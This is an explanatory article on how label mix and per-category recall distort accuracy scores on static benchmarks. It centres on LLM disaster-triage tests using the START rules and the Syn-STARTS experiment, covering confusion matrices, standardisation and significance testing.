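# Why a single accuracy score on a static benchmark can mislead: label mix and category-specific errors in language model evaluation

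## What an accuracy score on a fixed test set measures

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. To measure how well a model does a task, researchers usually give it a benchmark, which is a set of test items with known answers, and count how many it gets right. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that the items and answers are fixed and every model gets the same ones. This makes scores easy to produce and compare. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on such automated tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as common and useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources, but unable to meet every aim of an evaluation.

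*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) is a static benchmark of 87 short descriptions of injured people, taken from materials that teach medical staff to sort casualties after a disaster. Each description's label is the answer given in those materials, one of four levels of urgency. The label mix of a test set is the share of its items that carry each label. *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025), a later project that builds on the benchmark, lists 33 "immediate" cases, 25 "minor", 22 "delayed" and only 7 "deceased" across adults and children. Those shares reflect what the training materials happened to contain. The writers of those materials presumably wanted to cover the sorting rules rather than imitate any particular disaster.

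### From a reply to a mark

A model replies in sentences, which a scoring program has to turn into a label before it can score them. The simplest way to make this possible is to specify the reply's format in the prompt. In the prompt that Kirch and colleagues wrote and Hagiwara and colleagues reused, the model plays a doctor at a football stadium where a bomb has gone off. The prompt describes the four levels of urgency, then a patient, and specifies a reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. One field holds the model's reasoning and another, called "action", holds its choice. The scoring program then compares the action field with the test set's label.

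Other test makers let the model write more freely and then search its reply for the answer. For multiple-choice questions, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs search patterns (such as "the answer is" followed by a letter), then gives the question and the reply to a second, smaller language model, which returns the letter it finds. If the two methods disagree, the smaller model's letter counts. For questions without options, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) has a second model compare the reply with the reference answer and return a 1 or a 0.

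Sometimes no answer can be extracted from a reply because the model refused or rambled. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) marks such a reply wrong, while *ABCD* (2026) fills in a random answer, which is occasionally right. The choice makes little difference when models follow the required format, as about 98% of outputs did for most models in *ABCD*. On a test with four options, random answers for the remaining 2% would add half a percentage point on average. The choice matters a good deal for a model that often breaks the format, because it can lose many points without giving a wrong answer. Kirch and colleagues therefore count refusals and malformed replies as a separate type of error.

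Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. A model that labels 74 of the 87 *TRIAGE* cases correctly has an accuracy of 85%.

### The START rules

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need treatment. After a bombing or a train crash, there are more casualties than the first responders can treat at once, so they have to decide whom to treat first. Many of them use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a Californian hospital and its local fire department devised in 1983. A responder needs less than 60 seconds per patient, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022), and the main aim is to find the people who could die within the hour without treatment.

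The responder gives each patient a coloured tag. CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a reference page from the US health department, defines the colours. Green ("minor") is for injuries unlikely to get worse over days. Yellow ("delayed") is for serious and possibly life-threatening injuries that should stay stable for several hours. Red ("immediate") is for patients who need medical attention within an hour, often within minutes. Black ("expectant" or "deceased") is for patients unlikely to survive, given their injuries and the care available; they receive pain relief and palliative care.

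To choose the colour, the responder goes through five checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that yields a tag:

1. Walking. A patient who can walk gets a green tag.
2. Breathing. If the patient is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. If breathing then starts, the tag is red; if it does not, the tag is black.
3. Breathing rate. More than 30 breaths a minute means red.
4. Circulation. The tag is red if there is no pulse at the wrist, or if colour takes more than two seconds to return to a fingernail after the responder presses it (the "capillary refill" time).
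5. Obeying commands. A patient who cannot follow a simple instruction gets a red tag. A patient who can gets a yellow one.

One case from Hagiwara and colleagues is a 70-year-old man with a crushed leg. He cannot walk, so he is not green. He is breathing, at 22 breaths a minute, his capillary refill takes one second, and he obeys commands, so he is yellow. If he were breathing 32 times a minute, the third check would make him red and the responder would skip the last two. A patient can be classified as red in four ways but as yellow in only one, by failing the walking test and passing every later check.

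START suits a benchmark because its rules give one correct tag for each set of written findings, even though doctors may disagree about what a patient needs. Accuracy here therefore measures only agreement with START. A model that applied the rules perfectly would score 100% whether or not the rules pick out the right patients, and Wisnesky and colleagues cite an earlier review which concluded that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable tool in disasters.

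### What lies behind one figure

Suppose a model tags 100 START cases, with the following (fictitious) result.

| True tag | Model gave green | Model gave yellow | Model gave red | Model gave black | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Yellow | 1 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Red | 0 | 3 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All cases | 39 | 17 | 36 | 8 | 100 |

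A table like this is a confusion matrix. Each row holds the cases with one true tag, and the columns show which tags the model gave them. The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 38 + 12 + 27 + 8 = 85, so the accuracy is 85%. The last column shows the label mix, which is 40% green, 20% yellow, 30% red and 10% black.

Each row gives the recall for one tag, which is the share of cases with that true tag that the model tags correctly. Recall is 95% for green (38 out of 40), 90% for red, 80% for black, and only 60% for yellow (12 out of 20). The accuracy of 85% is the average of these four recalls, weighted by the label mix, and no single tag has a recall of 85%.

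Reading down a column gives a tag's precision, the share of the model's uses of that tag that are correct. The model tagged 36 patients red and was right about 27, a precision of 75%. A badly hurt patient would care about recall, which measures how often people in that state get the red tag. Precision would matter to a surgeon waiting for the red-tagged patients, because one in four of them should have gone elsewhere.

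### Over-triage and under-triage

The model in the table tagged fifteen of the hundred patients incorrectly. It over-triaged eleven, rating them more urgent than they were: two green cases tagged yellow, seven yellow cases tagged red, and two black cases tagged red. It under-triaged the other four, rating them less urgent than they were: one yellow case tagged green and three red cases tagged yellow.

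Black-tagged patients are the worst hurt but are treated after red-tagged ones. Kirch and colleagues rank the tags by the resources each takes up and put black just below red. Calling a black case red therefore counts as over-triage, which makes sense because the mistake sends a team rushing to someone it probably cannot save.

Medical researchers turn such counts into rates, but they use different denominators. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* examines a simpler decision than START, whether a patient's condition should call out the hospital's trauma team. Of 384 severely injured patients, 44 did not meet the criteria for a call-out, an under-triage rate of 11.5%, or one minus the recall. Of the 1,802 patients who did meet the criteria, 1,462 were not severely injured, an over-triage rate of 81.1%, or one minus the precision. *The advanced machine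 learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage*, a simulation on American and Swedish trauma records, instead divides the number of over-triaged patients by all patients with minor injuries. Applied to the Norwegian counts, that definition would give 1,462 out of 2,124, or 69%. The same decisions about the same patients can give either rate, so an over-triage rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

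Under-triage harms the patient who gets the wrong tag. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* compared 219 under-triaged patients with about 2,000 whom ambulance crews had sorted correctly. Within 30 days, 19% of the under-triaged patients had died, against 16% of the others, but at equal injury severity the odds of dying were 2.3 times as high for the under-triaged. The study is observational, and under-triaged patients may differ in ways that a severity score does not capture. Still, a higher risk of death is what one would expect when a person with a life-threatening injury waits longer for treatment.

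Over-triage harms other patients, because someone who could have waited takes up a surgeon or an ambulance that another patient needed at once. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings*, reviewed 220 incidents and found that, on average, 59% of the survivors whom responders sent to hospital or evacuated were not critically injured. Across the major bombings, deaths among the critically injured rose almost linearly with the over-triage rate. Neeki, DuMontier and colleagues (2021), in *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents*, compared two attacks. In the London bombings of 2005, where physicians helped to sort casualties on the scene, over-triage by the helicopter service's teams was 35% and 15% of the critically injured died; at the World Trade Center in 2001 the figures were 70% and 38%. These two events differ in almost everything, so comparing them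 cannot establish whether over-triage raises mortality. A simulation, *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007), also gives reason for caution about the correlation. It found that more over-triage could go with more deaths or with fewer, depending on whether the rate had risen because the sorting had changed or because the incident had produced a different number of critical patients. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per staffed treatment place mattered more.

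So the harm from over-triage depends on how stretched the hospitals are, while under-triage harms an identifiable person every time. Official tolerances reflect this difference. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the American College of Surgeons recommends at most 5% under-triage but suggests that up to 35% over-triage may be acceptable. For disasters, *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* cites 5% under-triage and 50% over-triage. The problem with denominators makes the exact ratio unreliable, but the field does not treat the two errors as interchangeable.

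Accuracy counts these errors equally. Calling a red patient yellow lowers the score in the table by one point, and so does calling a green patient yellow. A second model could make eleven under-triage errors and four over-triage errors and also score 85%.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's work on statistics for AI evaluation, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. An emergency service needs a further step, because its casualties may be of the same kinds as those in the benchmark but arrive in different proportions. For example, a bus that slides into a ditch may produce mostly green tags, while a collapsed building will not.

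In one set of synthetic triage tests by Hagiwara and colleagues, two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both averaged 85%. That figure alone gives no basis for choosing between them. It does not show whether they got the same patients wrong, or whether they would still score equally in a disaster with a different mix of triage tags.

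## How the label mix moves the score of an unchanged model

Accuracy, as the table above showed, is the average of a model's recalls, weighted by the label mix. To put this as a formula, suppose a set has N items, of which nₖ have the true label k, and the model's recall on that label is rₖ. The model then gets nₖrₖ of those items right. Adding up over the labels and dividing by N gives

A = Σ πₖrₖ

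where πₖ = nₖ/N is the share of label k and Σ stands for a sum over all the labels. For the model in the table, taking green, yellow, red and black in turn, this is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.85.

Now give the same model a second test set, with shares π′ₖ, and suppose that the cases within each label are of the same kind as before. The recalls stay put and the score changes by

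A′ − A = Σ (π′ₖ − πₖ)rₖ

Suppose the cases from the bus in the ditch are 70% green, 15% yellow, 10% red and 5% black, and those from the collapsed building are 10% green, 40% yellow, 40% red and 10% black (all invented figures). The model scores 88.5% on the bus cases and 77.5% on the building cases, although its accuracy on each colour category is the same in both.

### How far the score can move

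Label shares are never negative and add up to 100%, so accuracy always lies between the lowest and highest recall. This model could score anything from 60%, on a set of only yellow cases, to 95%, on a set of only green ones. If all the recalls were equal, the label mix would not affect accuracy.

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) trained a neural network to tell apart two classes of artificial data, using equal numbers of each. They then tested it on sets in which the first class made up 10% of the items, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. Accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4% with no steady trend, which suggests that the network was about equally good at both classes.

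Real test sets rarely consist of a single label, so a tighter limit is more useful. The total variation distance between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. It equals the fraction of cases that one would have to swap for cases with another label to turn one mix into the other. Each swap changes the expected number of correct answers by at most the gap between the highest and lowest recall. Therefore

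|A′ − A| ≤ (total variation distance) × (highest recall − lowest recall)

The distance between the bus and building label mixes is 0.60, because green loses 60 percentage points and the other three tags gain them. The model's recall differs by at most 0.35 between tags, so the score could fall by at most 21 points. It falls by only 11 because half of the swaps replace a green case with a red one, and the model's recall is nearly as high on red as on green.

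The limit is useful when nobody knows the exact target mix (the label mix of the setting where the model will be used). An emergency planner who is confident that the target mix differs from the benchmark's by no more than 0.10 can conclude that this model's accuracy will be within 3.5 points of its benchmark score, provided that its recalls are the same in both settings.

### When two models change places

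The label mix can also change which of two models scores higher, so it matters even to someone who only wants to know which is better. The example below uses two invented models, P and Q, and two invented test sets.

| Tag | Recall of P | Recall of Q | Cases in first set | Share in first set | Share in second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.95 | 0.80 | 18 | 33.3% | 25% |
| Yellow | 0.60 | 0.80 | 11 | 20.4% | 25% |
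| Red | 0.90 | 0.80 | 22 | 40.7% | 25% |
| Black | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3 | 5.6% | 25% |

On the first set, P gets on average 45 of the 54 cases right, or 83.3%. Q scores 80%, as it would on any mix. On the second set, P drops to 73.8%, more than six points below Q. P leads on the first set because that set has 40 green and red cases, which P handles well, and only three black cases, which it handles poorly.

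If pₖ and qₖ are the recalls of models P and Q on label k, and πₖ is that label's share of the benchmark, then P's accuracy minus Q's is Σ πₖ(pₖ − qₖ). P scores higher under some mixes and Q under others exactly when each model has the higher recall on at least one label. If one model's recall is at least as high as the other's on every label, it cannot score lower under any mix.

The number of cases that must change to reverse the ranking depends on the size of the lead. P is ahead by 15 points on green and behind by 30 on black, so swapping a green case for a black one reduces P's lead more than any other swap. After four such swaps in the first set, both models get an expected 43.2 cases right. A fifth puts Q ahead, so changing five of the 54 patients is enough to reverse the ranking. A test maker could easily have chosen those five differently.

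The same arithmetic applies to categories other than labels, such as a question's subject, and measured results suggest that these categories often meet the condition for a reversal. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts existing benchmark items into categories and ranks models within each. For English items, the median model's best and worst ranks across subjects were five places apart. Among pairs of models with similar overall scores, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median gap between their category profiles was 4.5 to 5 points, depending on whether items were grouped by subject, skill or degree of cultural specificity. A lead of about a point is therefore often what remains after larger category differences partly cancel out.

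A model that is more accurate than another in every category is also more accurate on every mixture of those categories. This doesn't hold for AUROC, which researchers use to judge warning scores. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. In a pooled test set, the two answers may come from different tasks, so the result also depends on how scores compare across tasks. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty on 11,019 saved answers from four tasks. They found 66 comparisons in which one method won on each task separately but lost on some mixture of the four.

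Even for accuracy, the guarantee requires that both models answer the same mix of items. Suppose a new model is two points worse than the one in the first example on every tag. It scores 86.5% on the bus crash, while the better model scores 77.5% on the collapsed building. Comparing figures from two different test sets can therefore make the worse model look better.

### Separating the mix from the recalls

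The obvious remedy is to reweight both scores to the same label mix. Statisticians have done the same with death rates since the 1840s. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the method to a dispute at the Statistical Society of London. In December 1843, Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing the health of districts by the average age of the people who died there. A month later, the actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that no two districts have the same distribution of ages. A district with many young families will have many young people among its dead, however healthy it is. Neison calculated what each district's average age at death would have been if its population had London's age distribution.

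Demographers now call this direct standardisation. To standardise a death rate, they multiply the district's rate at each age by that age group's share of a chosen standard population and add up the products. Reweighted accuracy, Σ πₖrₖ, is the same calculation with labels in place of age groups, recalls in place of death rates and the target mix in place of the standard population.

Someone has to choose the standard, and the choice can matter as much as it did for P and Q. Keiding and Clayton report that in 1915 Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher complained that different standard populations gave different answers, and that people would usually object to any one of them. In 1934 the statistician Udny Yule discussed a neutral-looking alternative, the plain average of the rates at all ages, which corresponds to a model's balanced accuracy. This average is also a standard, with equal numbers in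 every group, which few real populations have.

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how much of an existing gap between two scores comes from the mix. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a way to calculate this in 1955. Suppose P's makers tested it on a set with shares πₖ and Q's makers tested theirs on a set with shares ρₖ. Kitagawa's formula splits the difference into two sums:

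A(P) − A(Q) = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) × (πₖ + ρₖ)/2 + Σ (πₖ − ρₖ) × (pₖ + qₖ)/2

The first sum weights the differences in recall by the average of the two mixes, and the second weights the differences in mix by the average of the two models' recalls. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* applies the formula to mothers' ages and to single and multiple births. It interprets the mix part as the difference there would be if only the proportions of the groups differed and the rates within them were equal.

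Suppose P's reported score is 83.3%, from the 54 cases, and Q's is 80%, from the set with equal shares. P appears to lead by 3.3 points. By Kitagawa's formula, the difference in label mix adds 4.8 points to P's lead and the difference in recall subtracts 1.5. P was tested on the mix that was easier for it, and if both models were scored on the average of the two mixes, Q would lead by 1.5 points.

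The split depends on which test set's mix is used, though. Under the mix of P's test set, the recall part is +3.3 points and the mix part is zero, because Q scores 80% on any mix. Under Q's equal shares, the recall part is −6.3 and the mix part is +9.6. Kitagawa's figures are the averages of these two splits, whose recall parts have opposite signs. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe a second version of the method that keeps the interaction between mix and rates as a third part. With Q as the reference, that part is the whole 9.6 points, which suggests that the two models are good at different things and that no single figure can describe the difference in recall. Kitagawa similarly warned in 1964 that no summary statistic could replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates.

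Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the rates and proportions, not the individual records. If a developer publishes the number of cases and the recall for each label, anyone else can do the calculation.

Engineers who monitor a working system face the same problem over time. If accuracy falls in March, the model may have become worse, or the March data may have included more of the kinds of cases it always tended to get wrong. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, note that common alarms track the overall error rate, so they can go off when only the mix of cases has changed. They built a detector that tracks the recalls instead. On synthetic data and four real datasets, it raised no excess false alarms when only the label mix changed, while detectors based on the error rate did.

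### What has to stay the same

All of this assumes that the recall for each category stays the same when the label mix changes. Saerens and colleagues explain when this holds using the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit 50% of their subjects from people with a disease and 50% from people without it. In the general population, far fewer people have the disease. If the researchers selected subjects only by whether they had the disease, and not by their symptoms or test results, each group should resemble the same group in the general population, and only the proportions of the two groups should differ.

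Machine learning researchers call this label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, write it as p(x|y) = q(x|y), where x is the case, y is its label, and p and q are the probabilities in the old and new settings. This means that cases with a given label follow the same distribution in both settings. Lipton and colleagues show that a fixed model's recalls then stay the same, as does every row of its confusion matrix when divided by the row total. This is because the model's output depends only on the case, not on its label. If the red cases in the new setting are of the same kinds and in the same proportions as before, the model will call the same fractions of them red, yellow, green and black.

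Lipton and colleagues call the assumption "strong but reasonable" in many practical situations where the label causes the model's input. For example, pneumonia causes a cough and shadows on an X-ray, and an outbreak in January makes pneumonia more common without changing those effects. They also require that every label in the new setting occur in the old one. A benchmark with no black cases can't be used to measure recall for black, even with reweighting.

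START does not fit this picture very well, because a patient's breathing rate helps to determine the tag rather than the other way round. Red patients can also differ from one incident to another, since there are four ways to get that tag. Smoke in a tunnel might produce many who breathe too fast, while falling masonry might produce many with head injuries who cannot follow an instruction. If a model recognised 98% of the first group and 70% of the second (again, invented figures), its recall on red would be an average of the two rates, weighted by the number of patients in each group.

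The model's information about the mix must also stay the same. A doctor who knows that an illness has become common will, rightly, diagnose it on weaker evidence. Saerens and colleagues adjusted their network in the same way, multiplying its probability for each class by the ratio of the class's new share to its old one and rescaling the results to add up to one. When the first class made up 10% of the test set, this raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. Such an adjustment changes the recalls, so the old ones no longer apply. A language model that receives one patient at a time, with the same instructions, has no information about how many patients of each kind are coming. But if a tester rewrote the prompt to describe a bus crash instead of a bombing, the new description might suggest milder injuries and change the model's tags.

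Current work on language models also relies on label shift. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a judge, a model that marks another model's answers, which accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, the judge accepts 45% + 15% = 60% of them, so the model's score is too high. If 90% are correct, it accepts 84%, which is too low. Anyone who knows the judge's two recalls can calculate the true 50% from the 60%. Lee and colleagues measure the recalls on a sample marked by people and assume that they also hold for new answers, even if the share of correct answers differs. In their simulations, this correction stayed unbiased as the shares diverged, while several alternatives did not.

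Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt both times. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a stronger model may make subtler mistakes, and a judge that caught 70% of the clumsy ones will probably catch fewer of these. They recognise part of this problem when they acknowledge that an answer's length and style may also affect a judge's decisions.

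### When the cases within a label get harder

Medical researchers have long known that recall measured in one setting may not hold in another. A diagnostic test's sensitivity is its recall on people who have the disease, and its specificity is its recall on people who do not. Textbooks often treat both as fixed properties of the test. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that studies could misjudge a test by including too narrow a range of patients, and the resulting variation between settings is now called the spectrum effect.

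Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between groups of people. Most diseases are a matter of degree. A doctor diagnoses diabetes when blood glucose exceeds a certain level, and any measurement of glucose is slightly off. The error rarely matters for someone far above or below the cut-off, but it can put someone close to it on the wrong side. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many of the people tested are close to the cut-off. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into a pregnancy or not pregnant, than in the wider community, where some are only a few days pregnant.

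Accuracy can differ substantially between populations even when the label mix is the same. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease, and applied a test to each. In the first, the underlying measurements formed a single peak, with many people near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the ill and the healthy formed two separate peaks, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. Accuracy was therefore 93.0% in the first population and 98.8% in the second. Reweighting by label would not reveal this difference, because the label shares are identical.

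In their hypothetical example, a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection finds two reports on it. One compared hospital patients who had an infection with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Because the two are equal, reweighting gives an accuracy of 97% for any mix, and the doctor might conclude that the mix can be ignored. The other report covers the general population, of whom 10% had an infection. Sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 92%, which gives an accuracy of 90%. The seven-point drop comes entirely from patients who are harder to classify than those in the hospital study.

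Outside simulations, Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between a disease's prevalence and the test's sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for every point that prevalence rose, or by 2 to 10 points over a 20-point rise. Sensitivity and specificity, which are the recalls for the two classes, can also change for separate reasons. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, which examines the diagnosis of a stomach bacterium under the microscope, sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is and on other conditions that can hide it, while specificity depends on what other conditions are present in people without the disease.

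A language model that reads "31 breaths a minute" makes no measurement error, so the mechanism does not apply directly to written START cases. But written cases also differ in difficulty. One may state every finding in the order of the five checks, while another may mention the breathing rate in the middle of a list of irrelevant injuries. If a second test set has more of the difficult cases, the recalls will probably fall, and a score calculated from the old recalls will be too high.

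Keiding and Clayton recount that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard met a version of this problem in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors in the records died. The expected number, based on the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, was 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors were concentrated in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. With separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result. For START, an evaluator could divide the red cases by the check that made them red, reweight again, and see whether the score changes.

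## The triage experiment that changed only the tag mix

Measuring how much the label mix affects a real model's accuracy requires two test sets that have different mixes but the same kinds of cases within each tag. There are usually too few human-written cases to build them. *TRIAGE* has 87, of which 54 describe adults (18 green, 11 yellow, 22 red and 3 black). The other 33 describe children (7 green, 11 yellow, 11 red and 4 black), whom responders sort with a variant of START called JumpSTART. A test set with equal numbers of adults for each tag could contain at most twelve patients, because only three adults are tagged black.

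Hagiwara and colleagues used a language model to write more patient cases. Their collection, Syn-STARTS, has 2,000 cases, 500 for each tag, so they could assemble many sets with any mix of tags they wanted and compare the scores.

### Writing and checking the cases

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, generated the patient cases. Each prompt named a tag, set out the five START checks and showed examples of finished cases. The model returned a short description of a patient and a separate list of findings, such as the breathing rate and whether the patient could walk. The findings had to lead to the requested tag, and the description had to include enough information for a reader to work out that tag.

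Each case must then pass three checks: the findings lead to the requested tag under START, the case is medically plausible, and the description agrees with the findings. The program discards any case that fails and asks for another until it has enough for that tag.

This procedure satisfies label shift almost by construction. All the black cases come from the same process, so a set with fourteen of them has more of the same sort of patient than a set with three. Two human-written benchmarks would almost never match so closely, because their writers have different habits and ideas of what makes a good question.

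Hagiwara and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic cases looked real. Three doctors each judged 20 pairs, each containing one synthetic case and one *TRIAGE* case with the same tag, and tried to pick out the synthetic one. They could not tell the two kinds of case apart. But a case can look authentic and still be unusually easy to sort.

### Scores under the two mixes

Hagiwara and colleagues built ten sets of 54 synthetic cases with the same tag mix as the adult *TRIAGE* cases, and ten sets of 56 with 14 of each tag. They ran six models on all of them, using the prompt about the bomb at the football stadium. The table shows each model's average accuracy. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the mix had no effect. The last column comes from ten larger sets, also with equal numbers of each tag.

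| Model | Adult *TRIAGE* mix, 54 cases | Equal mix, 56 cases | p-value | Equal mix, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 20% | 0.67 | 22% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 86% | 86% | 0.53 | 83% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 58% | 53% | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 92% | 92% | 0.90 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 78% | 0.00 | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 81% | 0.04 | 82% |

When the mix changed from the adult *TRIAGE* shares to equal shares of each tag, GPT-3.5 lost seven points and GPT-4 lost four, while Claude Opus 4 and Mixtral scored the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tied on the adult mix, so GPT-4 led by three points with equal shares.

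The experiment needed ten sets per mix because the score on a set of this size varies from one set to another. Hagiwara and colleagues measured this variation by giving the models equal-mix sets of 12, 20, 56, 100 and 200 cases, again ten of each size. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of the ten scores fell from 12.9 points with 12 cases to 2.3 points with 200. For GPT-4 it fell from 5.8 to 1.8 points, and for Claude Opus 4 from 5.3 to 1.7.

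If each case were an independent draw, the standard deviation would shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so going from 12 to 200 cases would cut it by a factor of 4.1. The average factor across the six models was close to that, at 3.9. The decline is less steady than Hagiwara and colleagues describe, since the standard deviation rises between 20 and 56 cases for both GPT-4 and Mistral-7B. Some unevenness is expected because each standard deviation is based on only ten scores.

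With around 55 cases, the noise is nearly as large as the effect. GPT-3.5's score drops by seven points on average, but a tester who compared only one set with each mix would see no drop about one time in eight, and could then conclude that the mix does not matter.

The larger sets also make it harder to separate the models that reacted to the mix from those that did not. Because these sets contain far more cases, they give a better estimate of accuracy under the equal mix. Compared with that estimate, GPT-3.5 falls by six points and GPT-4 by three, but Claude 3 Haiku also falls by six and Mixtral by three. Hagiwara and colleagues are surely right to conclude that sensitivity to the mix depends on the model, but their data do not support a clear division into two sensitive models and four insensitive ones.

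### Which tags pulled the scores down

Moving to equal shares lowers green by 8.3 percentage points and red by 15.7, and raises yellow by 4.6 and black by 19.4, so the total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.241. By the bound derived earlier, GPT-3.5's seven-point drop requires a gap of at least 0.07 / 0.241, or 29 points, between its best and worst recalls. For GPT-4, the minimum is 17 points. These figures treat the average drops as exact, but GPT-3.5's drop is uncertain by about four points either way, and a three-point drop would lower its minimum to 12 points.

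The arithmetic also shows where the weak recalls must be. Writing r for the recall on each tag, the drop in accuracy is

A − A′ = 0.083 r(green) + 0.157 r(red) − 0.046 r(yellow) − 0.194 r(black)

The result is positive only if the model is worse, on a weighted average, at yellow and black than at green and red. Black gets about four times the weight of yellow because its share changes by about four times as much.

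Errors on yellow cases cannot fully explain GPT-3.5's drop from 85% to 78%, because even a model that got every yellow case wrong and every other case right would lose only 4.6 points. The two scores imply that GPT-3.5's recall on black was between roughly 41% and 80%, and lower than its recall on green or red. It could reach 80% only if its recall on yellow was about 32%. GPT-4's recall on black could be anywhere from about 55% to 97%, but at 97% it would recognise only about 27% of yellow cases.

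Hagiwara and colleagues averaged each model's confusion matrices over the ten sets of 200 and found that every model has its own pattern of mistakes. They attribute the drops in accuracy to these patterns. Their example is a model that confuses "immediate" (red) with "delayed" (yellow) cases, but that mistake does little to explain the drops. If a model tags yellow patients red, its recall on yellow falls, which can lower its accuracy by at most 4.6 points. If it tags red patients yellow, its score should rise under the equal mix, which has fewer red patients. How often the models missed black-tag patients matters more.

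Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) independently tested GPT-4 in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, giving it 391 human-written cases with nine prompts, ten times each. Its recall was 69.4% on green, 50.8% on yellow, 80.9% on red and 64.6% on black. Overall accuracy was 63.9% on this mix, in which more than half of the patients were green and 35 were red. Reweighting the recalls gives an accuracy of 70.0% for the adult *TRIAGE* mix and 66.4% for equal shares.

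Those last two figures differ by 3.6 points, close to the four-point drop that Hagiwara and colleagues found with other cases and another prompt. The change is also in the same direction and for the expected reason, since the model did worst on the yellow and black tags. This agreement is better evidence that GPT-4's drop is real than its p-value of 0.04.

Claude Opus 4's score did not change, but its recall may still differ between the four tags. A model with a recall of 100% on black, about 96% on green and red and 77% on yellow would score 92% under both mixes, because its strength on black would make up for its weakness on yellow. Only the recall for each tag can distinguish such a model from one that scores 92% on every tag.

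### How firm the differences are

Hagiwara and colleagues ran six significance tests, one for each model, and report no correction for multiple testing. At the usual threshold of 0.05, six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the mix never matters. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 here. GPT-4's result, with a p-value of 0.04, is no longer significant at that threshold, though GPT-3.5's still is.

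They also made an odd choice of test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired measurements, such as a patient's blood pressure before and after taking a drug. It takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly go in one direction. But their account of the comparison gives no pairing between the sets with the *TRIAGE* mix and the sets with the equal mix. If the pairs are arbitrary, listing the same twenty scores in another order could change the p-value.

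The text also gives a p-value below 0.001 for GPT-3.5, which an exact test on ten pairs cannot produce. Each difference can be positive or negative, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs. The most extreme result, with all ten differences in the same direction, has a two-sided p-value of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The "0.00" in the results table and the "p < 0.01" in a figure caption are both consistent with this value, so the text probably contains an error. The error does not affect the conclusion, since 0.002 would still pass the corrected threshold.

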